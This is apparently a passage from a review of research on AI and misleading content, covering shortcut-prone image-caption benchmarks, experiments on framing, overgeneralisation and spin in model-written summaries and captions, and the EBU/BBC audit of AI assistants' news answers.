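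A model can also take a shortcut by ignoring the picture or the caption entirely. Researchers can check for this by training one model on captions alone, one on photographs alone and one on both. The table shows such comparisons for four benchmarks. The first three rows come from small CLIP-based models that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested for *VERITE*, and the fourth comes from a Nepali-English benchmark called NEPOOC-M.

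| Benchmark | Captions only | Photographs only | Both | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings, one of the four swap rules | 50.0 | 53.7 | 84.3 | 50 |
| COSMOS | 72.6 | 64.4 | 66.9 | 50 |
| VERITE | 43.7 | 34.8 | 52.1 | about 33 |
| NEPOOC-M | 94.7 | 49.0 | 94.6 | 50 |

The figures are accuracy in percent, except for NEPOOC-M, where they are macro-F1 from 0 to 100. Within a row, a caption-only model that matches or beats the model with both inputs is a warning sign. Figures in different rows are not comparable.

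Adding the photographs made the model perform worse on COSMOS. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 200 of its pairs and found that 48% were false claims with a picture that merely illustrated or reinforced them, so a model that interpreted captions well didn't need the photographs. They found the opposite problem in VMU-Twitter, an older collection of tweets with many doctored images. A model given only the photographs scored 83.7%, compared with 80.5% for their best model with both inputs. In one example, a model with both inputs gave the same verdict on a photograph whichever of three captions accompanied it.

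### A benchmark solved by full stops

The clearest case of a shortcut is in *NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, August 2026), which pairs each of 545 images from Nepali misinformation cases with an accurate caption and a misleading one. Fact-checkers had already investigated most of the cases. About 79% of the captions are in Nepali, and the rest are in English or mix the two languages. The benchmark is meant to cover real cases like that of an official in Madhesh Province who used photographs of Delhi as evidence of new infrastructure in the province.

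A multilingual version of BERT that received only the captions scored 94.65, while the best model that also received the images scored 94.56. When Khatiwada gave the second model the wrong images, or plain black ones, at most one of its 228 verdicts changed.

The main reason was punctuation. Of the accurate captions, 97.8% ended in a full stop or a danda, the vertical stroke that ends a sentence in Nepali, compared with 10.8% of the misleading ones. Someone who can't read Nepali could reject every caption without a final stop and be right 93.5% of the time:

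(97.8% + 89.2%) / 2 = 93.5%

After Khatiwada removed all punctuation and retrained the models, the caption-only score fell to 73.9 and the score with images to 72.6. Caption length may explain part of the remaining performance, since accurate captions averaged 108 characters and misleading ones 72. Khatiwada concludes that the original scores measure how well models distinguish two styles of caption, and recommends routinely reporting caption-only results.

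NEPOOC-M pairs each image with both captions, which prevents a model from answering from the image alone but leaves the benchmark vulnerable to models that answer from the caption alone. NewsCLIPpings has the reverse design, with each caption appearing under both labels. VERITE combines the two designs, but this only reduces the problem, because its true captions appear in both true and swapped pairs while each false caption appears only once. A model that recognised every false caption and answered "true" to all the others would get 338 miscaptioned and 338 true pairs right without seeing a photograph, scoring 67.6%.

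The caption-only models of 2023 scored far below that limit. A current language model might come close, because it may have been trained on the Snopes and Reuters articles that the captions came from. 5Pils-OOC has no such limit. It pairs each photograph with both captions, as NEPOOC-M does, and GPT-4 wrote all the accurate ones as short factual sentences. The detectors in Tonglet and colleagues' comparison could not have learned this difference in style, because they were trained on other data. Anyone who trains a detector on similar pairs, or reports a much higher score on 5Pils-OOC, should also test the captions alone.

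### Finding the misleading words

An editor may not know what to fix even when a model correctly classifies a pair. *MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, October 2026) describes a model that classifies a pair and marks the misleading words in its caption. The model is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, and adds features from two other image models. It classified pairs with an F1 score of 0.968, where calling every pair manipulated would score about 0.75. But it marked no words in 207 of the 446 manipulated pairs (46%). Prasad and Chakravarthi suggest that its word-marking component relies on a single summary of the whole pair, which may lose the links between individual words and parts of the image.

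The classification score is weak evidence about real photographs because the image-caption pairs come from *DGM4+*, for which Singh, Amarsinghe and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate 5,000 images of people in front of absurd backgrounds. One shows a teacher calmly addressing students on Mars. Of the captions, 2,000 describe the image literally, 1,500 add an emotion, such as "appears anxious", and 1,500 describe something unrelated.

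Prasad and Chakravarthi call 40% of their training pairs authentic, but that is exactly the share of literal captions in DGM4+, so these pairs seem to be generated images with literal captions. The captions may also reveal the answer, because Singh and colleagues kept place names out of the literal captions but used templates for the others that drew on a list of more than 10,000 cities. Testing a model on the captions alone would show how much this helps it. The researchers also used the same validation set to choose the final version of the model and to report its score, which may make the score slightly too high.

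*MiD-VLM* compares its 96% accuracy with 19% for HAMMER, an earlier detector, but the two figures measure different things. Singh and colleagues counted every image as manipulated because of its background, so HAMMER lost points for accepting an absurd image with a literal caption, whereas MiD-VLM was apparently scored as correct for accepting the same kind of pair. When Singh and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller relative of the model behind MiD-VLM, whether the scenes were plausible, it rejected only 33% of them.

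### What search adds

Tonglet and colleagues measured the value of web search by removing parts of COVE and testing it on 1,500 pairs from NewsCLIPpings. Without reverse image search results, COVE's F1 score for verdicts fell from 88 to 77. Its scores for recovering the context fell much further, from 48 to 8 for dates and from 56 to 10 for locations.

COVE could evidently reach many correct verdicts without identifying when or where a photograph was taken. That is plausible for automatically swapped captions, which often get the people or objects in the picture wrong as well as the event. This approach would work less well on the caption about the war, whose false parts are the date and the cause.

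These figures come from small open models released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to how much search would help a large multimodal model now. A newer model would probably need search less because it would recognise more photographs unaided, but it might also search more skilfully and judge the results better. Tonglet and colleagues did not test closed models, though they expected COVE to improve with stronger models.

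Even perfect retrieval might not be enough to catch misleading captions. The closed models that Wu and colleagues tested missed more than a quarter of the subtle distortions, even though they had the original article.

### Familiar photographs and breaking news

All the real photographs in these benchmarks come from published sources, and many have been online for years. The fact-checks behind VERITE date from 2001 to January 2023. A model trained on web pages since then may have seen the Murmansk bridge together with the Reuters correction, and could give the right answer from memory. Remembering corrections would be useful because people often recirculate old pictures, but it wouldn't show that the model could check a new photograph. Researchers could separate the two abilities by comparing results on photographs published before and after a model's training data ends.

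Breaking news is also difficult for systems that search the web. There may be no earlier copy of the photograph, and the first pages to carry it may repeat the false caption. In its standard form, COVE does not filter out unreliable websites, so it could treat that caption as evidence of the photograph's true context.

5Pils-OOC can't show how often this would happen, because it contains only photographs whose origin fact-checkers had established. Tonglet and colleagues also required a known reason for taking each picture and a known date or place. The dataset therefore leaves out photographs that nobody could trace, which are the ones where a detector should most often return "can't tell" instead of a verdict.

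The scoring doesn't reward a system for answering "unknown". Each pair is labelled either accurate or out of context, so COVE's "unknown, probably accurate" counts as "accurate", and a plain "unknown" counts as whichever verdict the system gives more often. A detector that guesses confidently can therefore score as well as one that reports when it lacks evidence, although the second would be much more useful to someone deciding whether to share a new photograph.

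## Controlled experiments on AI-written summaries and captions

Controlled experiments on summaries and captions test whether a model produces false framing, whereas the benchmarks of wrongly paired photographs test whether it notices false framing. Researchers give the model a source, such as an article, an abstract or a news photograph, and compare the model's text with it. Because every model works from the same material, researchers can vary the model, the request or the source one at a time. These experiments leave out mistakes that arise when a chatbot searches for its own sources, which audits of deployed assistants can detect.

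### Slant in news summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi, who found the South African meat "scandal" example, measured how often models' news summaries have an interpretive slant. They used 15,499 summaries that 27 systems had written for two earlier studies. The systems summarised BBC articles from XSum, a collection that pairs each article with a one-sentence human summary. Reducing an article to one sentence forces the writer to choose what to emphasise, so differences in framing should show up clearly.

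Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled each summary "framed" or "not framed" by majority vote. Evaluative wording, blame or selective emphasis could each qualify a summary as framed. A linguistics expert then labelled 320 of the summaries, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. The expert labels and the models' majority labels differed fairly often, with a kappa of 0.616.

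Pastorino and Moosavi used the 320 summaries to correct for the jury's mistakes. The experts agreed with 77.8% of its "framed" labels, and they also found a slant in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had called "not framed". Each summary s therefore gets a weight w_s of 0.778 if the jury called it framed and 0.163 if it did not. The framing rate of a set S of summaries is the average weight:

FR(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ_s w_s

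If the jury flags a share q of the summaries, this becomes

FR = 0.163 + 0.615q

The rate must lie between 16.3% and 77.8%, and a gap of ten percentage points between two systems in the jury's labels becomes a gap of about six points in the rate. The rate of about 53% for human summaries of political stories means the jury flagged roughly 60% of them.

The correction assumes that a flag is equally reliable whichever system wrote the summary, which is unlikely. If a system rarely slants its summaries, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms, and the formula will overstate how often it slants them. The experts also checked only machine-written summaries, so the rates for human-written summaries depend on weights estimated from machine text.

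Large models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often had higher framing rates than the human summaries. Nearly all of them did on politics, and many did on health and science, where the human rate was 31%. Small models such as BART and FLAN-T5 were often below the human rates, but Pastorino and Moosavi attribute this largely to poor writing, since a garbled sentence may not express any slant. Within a model family, larger versions had slightly lower rates.

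Extra training on XSum lowered models' rates by 8 to 19 percentage points. This is not very surprising, because these models had learned to imitate the kind of summary used as the human baseline.

A framed summary isn't necessarily false, so these rates don't measure how many summaries misled anyone. The slant may also come from the article, since a faithful summary of a BBC article that described a growing scandal could count as framed. Many of the human summaries are framed too, so a higher rate shows a departure from the BBC's usual practice, not from a neutral account. Length may also have affected the rates. In the paper, framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83, so many models apparently wrote far more than one sentence and had more room for slant.

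The systems range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the Claude 3 models, released in 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### Changes in tone and emphasis

A summary's slant matters more if the source didn't have it. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared the tone of each summary with the tone of its source, using 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. GPT-4o-mini classified every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the two labels differed.

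On average, the labels differed in 21.9% of cases. The table shows all changes and, separately, complete reversals, where a positive source got a negative summary or the other way round.

| Model | Interviews, any change | Interviews, reversal | Reviews, any change | Reviews, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 0.1% | 14.5% | 2.1% |
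| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 0.2% | 14.9% | 2.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.0% |

Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. The most common change was from negative to neutral in the interviews and from positive to neutral in the reviews. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, but they are more worrying, because a neutral summary of an enthusiastic review may still give a shopper the right idea of the product.

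Some of the smaller changes may come from the classifier. Suppose it mislabels one text in ten, and its mistakes on sources and summaries are independent. Nearly one pair in five would then appear to change tone even if every summary kept the tone of its source. Long interviews and short summaries are also very different kinds of text, which could affect the labels.

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favour the start of a source. They divided each source into thirds and used a language model to score how similar the summary was to each. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if the first third scored at least 0.05 higher than the middle third. This happened in 5.9% of cases on average. They did not count how often summaries favoured the middle by the same margin, which would have shown how much of this was chance. Writers also often put the most important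 information first, in which case a good summary should favour the beginning.

Position still matters if a review opens with praise and ends with a serious fault. The researchers tested one remedy that summarises each third of the text separately and gives each about a third of the final length. This guarantees some space for the ending, but the summary could still omit the fault. Another remedy makes the model less likely to choose negative words, which could turn a fair summary of bad news into a misleading one.

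All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and three of them are small. The exact percentages probably don't apply to current models.

### Conclusions broader than the study's

Tone is only a rough indication of meaning. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether summaries of scientific papers stated broader conclusions than the papers did. They looked for three changes:

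- A generic statement drops the limits on a result. One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 called the drug effective and safe for young people with the disease.
- The present tense turns a result about one sample into a standing fact. A study reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
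- A recommendation replaces a description. A paper described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in certain heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it as a preferred diet.

Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full articles about clinical studies. Tests of the older models began in early 2024, and the newer ones were tested in March 2025. Two researchers classified each text as having a broad or restricted conclusion. A third, who didn't know which texts came from models, checked 100 of them, and agreement measured by kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

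Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee did not run the test.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
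| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

The paper reports many of its results as odds ratios, which can sound larger than the underlying change. The odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 as for the original abstracts, but the number of texts with a broad conclusion was only about four and a half times as high (89 versus 20).

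Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but the evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak. It drew broad conclusions in 40 cases, almost the same number as ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that did differ significantly. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets their threshold of 0.025 for this analysis.

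Newer models were worse in the Llama and Claude families, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to write confident, widely applicable statements because people who rate answers during training may prefer them, but their experiment did not test this.

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26), but the effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek's broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the request works like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one. They tried only one wording, so another might work better. *Possible or Definite? (2026)* describes a more specific instruction for clinical notes, which is to keep uncertain statements uncertain. Its scoring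 also separates diagnoses that the model leaves out from those it keeps but makes sound more certain.

Temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's wording is, also affected the results. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot's website usually can't change this setting.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarise new research for other experts. The Journal Watch summaries did not contain significantly more broad conclusions than the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by the models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as in those from Journal Watch. This is good evidence that these models did worse than careful specialists, but university press offices, which have reasons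 to promote their universities' research, might also have done worse.

The three changes in wording are not equally serious. Few readers would draw a different conclusion about coffee from "does not" than from "did not". But another paper reported that a procedure for blocked leg arteries was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully, and DeepSeek called the procedure "safe and effective". That change could affect a patient's decision. An entailment model might also detect it, since being able to perform a procedure doesn't imply that the procedure works.

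Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, overstates these results by describing them as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is the difference between the 93 broad conclusions Llama 3.3 produced when asked for accuracy and the 20 in the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the original text had stated the broader conclusions, not whether the evidence justified them.

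### Spin that the abstract already contains

The original text is an unreliable standard when it is already misleading. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for presenting a trial's results in a way that makes a treatment seem better than the evidence shows. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models (2026)* cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that had failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

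Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether models repeat the spin in research abstracts. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that suggested the treatment had a benefit, although it had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes. For an earlier study, researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin, kept it within 25 words of the original length, and replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B".

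In one pair, a breast cancer trial measured how long patients went before their disease progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial had not shown that treatment A was better. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" and that the results slightly favoured it, while the rewritten version concluded that it was "not more effective".

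Yun and colleagues asked 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The models' ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the abstracts with spin. In the earlier study, the difference for clinicians and cancer researchers was 0.71 points.

The models then wrote plain-language summaries suitable for a ten-year-old or so. Three models rated the benefit again, this time from the summaries alone:

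| Model that rated the summaries | Extra benefit seen after spin, 30 cancer pairs | Extra benefit seen after spin, 150 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.47 points | 0.80 points |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.59 points | 1.69 points |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.32 points | 1.70 points |

The other 150 pairs came from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o removed the spin from those abstracts, and Yun and colleagues think this is probably why the differences were smaller.

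Models, not people, rated the summaries, and those models are easily influenced by spin. This makes the size of the effect uncertain, but it can't explain the whole result. The raters never saw the abstracts, so the summaries must have differed in some way that affected the ratings. It is unclear whether the models that wrote the summaries made the spin worse or only passed it on.

A support check would probably pass many of these summaries, because the abstract does support a statement such as "treatment A worked at least as well as the alternative." A better check would compare the summary with the trial's main result, which the abstract also reports, and show that the conclusion is stronger than the result justifies.

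Models could often recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether the cancer abstracts contained spin in 97% of cases, and the average for all 22 models was 67%. Yet models that were good at recognising spin still rated the treatments too favourably when nobody mentioned it. Li and colleagues found a similar gap with misleading headlines, which models corrected much better after someone had pointed out the problem.

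Asking the models to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the average difference on the cancer abstracts from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling them the correct answer about spin without asking them to look for it reduced the difference to 1.94. On the 150 other pairs, looking for spin first helped less. Yun and colleagues tested these remedies only on the ratings, so it isn't clear whether the remedies would also make the summaries fairer.

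### Captions for news photographs

A news caption combines what is visible in a photograph with facts from elsewhere, such as a person's name, the place and the event. A model can describe the visible content correctly and get everything else wrong, so a useful test would count the two kinds of error separately, which few tests do.

In *MUNIChus*, Chen, Plum and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 models write captions for BBC photographs in nine languages. The test set has 8,993 photographs. Most models received the photograph and an excerpt from its article, with instructions to name people, places and organisations. The researchers scored each caption by how closely its wording matched the BBC's, using two standard measures, BLEU-4 and CIDEr. They left out a measure that compares names because the software it needs works poorly in languages such as Sinhala and Urdu.

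Word matching is a poor way to detect false captions. BLEU-4, for example, counts matching sequences of one to four words. One BBC caption reads "Maren Mjelde won the Women's Super League in her final season with Chelsea". If a model wrote the same sentence with another player's name, 11 of the 13 words would match and the caption would score about 82 out of 100. The best model in the study averaged 8.4, because a true caption can use completely different words.

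The published examples show the same difficulty. The BBC described one photograph as "Patricia Tomlinson and her friends arranging flowers at Oak Court in Blaby". GPT-4o wrote "Residents at Oak Court enjoy a flower-arranging class in Blaby". It left out the name and added that the people lived there and were taking a class. Both additions might be true, but the score can't distinguish a correct paraphrase from an invented detail.

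A small open model, Aya-vision-8b, scored 56 on CIDEr after training on BBC captions, compared with 36 for GPT-4o given a few examples. It probably scored higher because it had learned the BBC's style, not necessarily because it was better at recognising who was in the picture.

Checking whether the article supports the caption wouldn't solve this problem. If an article names two politicians and the photograph shows only one, a caption naming the other could make a statement that the article supports, but the reader would still believe that the wrong person was in the picture.

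*A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models (2026)* scores names separately in captions of news videos. In one BBC clip, the open model Gemma 3 correctly identified 89-year-old Malcolm Metcalf, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video described "two pilots in the cockpit" and named nobody. In a Chilean clip, Gemma 3 named a Lieutenant Medina, and another model wrote only "a man in a military uniform". These cases aren't typical, since they show the largest differences between models, but they do show that leaving out a name is a different failure from giving the wrong one, because a caption that only describes uniforms and cockpits is not very informative but is less likely to mislead.

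Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *EAMA*, that the multimodal models of the time handled names poorly in news captions. They added training tasks in which a model had to pick out the relevant names and sentences.

*NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could identify the place and date of New York Times photographs. From the photograph alone, the models gave the exact place for 16.0% to 32.5% of the photographs and the exact date for only 0.8% to 3.2%. When they also received three articles that a search system had retrieved as relevant, the figures rose to 33.3% to 35.5% for places and 3.2% to 4.8% for dates. The collection it searched did not include the articles in which the test photographs had appeared.

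Requiring an exact date sets a high standard, and a person would usually fail too. But a caption that gives an exact date anyway presents a guess as fact.

Larger commercial models also had trouble. All seven chatbots in a Tow Center test failed to correctly identify where the ten agency photographs came from, according to an AFP report published by RNZ (2025). The chatbots had to investigate the pictures rather than write captions from an article. Someone still needs to measure how often current models put the wrong person, place or event in a caption when given both the photograph and its article.

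### Why the comparison matters

The experiments compare the models' writing with different things, and this affects what they can show.

| Study | What the researchers compared the output with | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pastorino and Moosavi | Human summaries of BBC articles | Summaries with a slant |
| Alessa and colleagues | The source's tone | Changes between positive, neutral and negative |
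| Peters and Chin-Yee | The source's conclusion, and expert summaries | Broader conclusions |
| Yun and colleagues | Output from the same abstract without spin | Higher ratings of a treatment's benefit |
| Chen and colleagues | The BBC's caption | Matching words |

Comparing models with human writers shows what readers would otherwise get, but the choice of writers can reverse the result. Peters and Chin-Yee found that experts did better than models. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research, found the opposite, with models' scientific summaries scoring 88.9% for faithfulness and people's plain-language summaries scoring 61.6%. The two sets of summaries came from different collections and had different purposes. A person explaining a cancer study to the public may add background that isn't in the paper, and a faithfulness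 check may count this as invention even if it is true and helpful.

Yun and colleagues' design avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need an ideal human summary. The two abstracts in each pair describe the same trial, so a difference in their ratings shows the effect of presentation. The design also comes closest to measuring the interpretation gap, since the models rate whether a treatment helps patients, not whether certain words appear. Its main drawback is the work of preparing the pairs. Experts made only 30, and the easier method of having GPT-4o remove the spin produced weaker effects. Replacing the three rating models with ordinary readers would make the results much more convincing.

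### What still applies to newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of Peters and Chin-Yee's test on models from 2026. Their method would be easy to reuse because the abstracts and classification rules are public. Until someone does, the figures for Llama 3.3 or ChatGPT-4o are weak evidence of how often a current model overstates a study's findings.

Related tests suggest that newer models make fewer outright errors when they read scientific papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal (2026)* compared models' answers about research on microbes and cancer with experts' answers. None of the 75 answers from GPT-5 or the 75 from Gemini 2.5 Pro contained invented or distorted information. Seven answers from the smaller GPT-5 Nano did, as did two from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

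The same models often omitted information that the experts had included. GPT-5 did so in 67 of its 75 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 68. Many of these omissions may have been harmless, and the models also added correct information that the experts had not mentioned.

Summaries can also lose signs of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection (2026)* examined shortened transcripts of Japanese medical videos on YouTube. The shortened versions tended to have fewer conversational expressions of uncertainty, which a speaker might use when hesitating. Formal expressions of uncertainty increased in some versions, but not enough to make up for the loss. Some spoken hesitation is only habit, so a shorter transcript without it isn't necessarily misleading.

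A recent model may not keep to a source even when given the right one. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir (2026)*, GPT-5.4 wrote autobiographical scenes for 60 days of a real person's life. It was given relevant excerpts from the person's records and told to use only what they confirmed and to state when information was missing. Its text still failed verification for 50 of the 60 days. Writing a memoir leaves far more room for invention than writing a summary, so this failure rate doesn't carry over to summaries of news or science.

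The results on spin may hold true of new models for longer than the rates of overstatement. Newer models are probably better at recognising spin, but in Yun and colleagues' experiment even the models that recognised it well were influenced by it when they had not been asked to look for it. A model that summarises an abstract accurately will repeat a misleading conclusion unless it compares that conclusion with the trial's results.

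## Journalists' audits of AI assistants

In the experiments on summaries and captions, researchers gave the model its source. A chatbot answering a question about the news has to find its own sources, decide which to trust and say where its information came from. Journalists have tested how well chatbots do this by asking the public versions questions and checking the answers by hand.

The largest of these audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Their 271 journalists graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity.

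### How the broadcasters tested the assistants

Every broadcaster used the same 30 core questions, based on what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers chose questions that as many broadcasters as possible had covered, and did not try to make them difficult. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, staff put each question to the free version of each assistant in a new chat. The organisers left out Google AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, because these often did not appear for the questions.

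Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material, for instance with "Use NPR sources where possible." Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test.

The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer. They graded it on five criteria:

- Accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotations.
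- Sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims.
- Opinion and fact, meaning whether a reader can tell them apart.
- Editorialising, meaning whether the assistant added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster.
- Context, meaning whether a non-expert gets enough information and enough of the relevant viewpoints to understand the answer.

Journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The sourcing question is close to a support check, and the context question is closer to asking whether the whole answer misleads. The audit therefore provides some evidence on whether a support check can replace a judgment of the whole answer.

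### What the 45% counts

The EBU's press release about the audit, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), puts the misrepresentation rate at 45% in its headline. News outlets repeated the claim, as in The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

The 45% figure is the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind. An answer that provided no links counted towards it, even if every statement was correct. The table shows each criterion separately, using the counts for the 2,709 graded answers to core questions.

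| Significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialising, in answers that used the broadcaster's material | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% | 6% |
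| Quotations, in answers that contained any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |

The rows overlap because an answer can have several problems. In total, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, which could be a wrong fact, a wrong quotation or both.

Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing problems, and without it the headline figure would fall from 45% to about 34%. Yet it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Its main faults were that 42% of its answers had no direct links, and that 54% used phrases such as "according to Radio France" without a supporting link. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini used such phrases because the prompt had asked for a particular broadcaster's material. If so, people who ask the same questions without that request would see fewer of them.

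Of the 2,221 answers that used a broadcaster's material, 15% significantly misstated or misquoted it, which is the figure closest to the press release's claim. Answers with these errors make up about 12% of all answers. That is still a lot of distorted journalism, but about a quarter of what the headline implies.

### Altered quotations and missing speakers

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published alongside the audit, sorts the errors into types and gives examples of each. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war", when he had called them "a very stupid thing to do". In another answer, ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president with a minister's remark that a minerals deal was "balanced and fair", although the cited article named the right speaker.

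Perplexity changed the meaning of a quotation about Turkey. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet". Software should be able to catch errors like this fairly easily by searching the cited page for the exact words, though translated quotations would need a more flexible comparison.

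A misleading answer is harder to catch when the assistant repeats a claim accurately but omits who made it. When asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview in which the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra gave this as his opinion. The claim appears on the cited page, so a checker that only looks for matching content might accept it. A good entailment model should reject it, because the interview shows only that Vondra holds this opinion.

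Assistants also presented news outlets as advocates. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported the criticism. This would mislead readers about SVT even if it didn't mislead them about Hungary.

### True statements without their context

Some answers misled by omission. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analysed extreme weather events in 2024", or about 11%. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

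A strict support check could flag this sentence because the word "analysed" is false of the other 190 events. Without that word, the sentence would be nearly as misleading but much harder to fault.

Old or unsuitable sources can also mislead readers. Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article is genuine and supported the claim when it was published. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a comedy segment from Radio France as evidence. A check that ignores a source's date and genre would miss both problems.

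Copilot also used an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports but gave only one side's view. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, without mentioning that the man was a cousin of US vice president JD Vance. An answer with omissions like these could still contain only correct statements.

The EBU and BBC do not report how many answers failed on context but passed on sourcing, which would be the most useful number for judging support checks. The published counts do set a minimum for Copilot, which had 157 answers with significantly insufficient context and 104 with significant sourcing problems. Even if all 104 also lacked context, the other 53 failed on context without a significant sourcing problem, which is at least 8% of Copilot's answers.

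These 53 answers did not necessarily mislead anyone, and the audit did not ask readers what they had concluded. SVT's journalists thought Copilot did badly on context because it gave the shortest answers. It once called the spread of bird flu among mammals worrying but did not explain how the virus spreads or whether people could catch it. A reader might come away more anxious than the facts justify, or might just look for a better explanation.

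### The questions and the graders

This kind of audit is more realistic than benchmarks because the questions came from real searches and the assistants ran on their default settings. The graders also knew the stories well enough to notice what was missing. A journalist at the Italian broadcaster Rai noticed that Copilot's account of the salvage of the sunken yacht *Bayesian* left out a diver's death, which had badly delayed the work. Someone who compared the answer only with its cited sources might have missed the omission.

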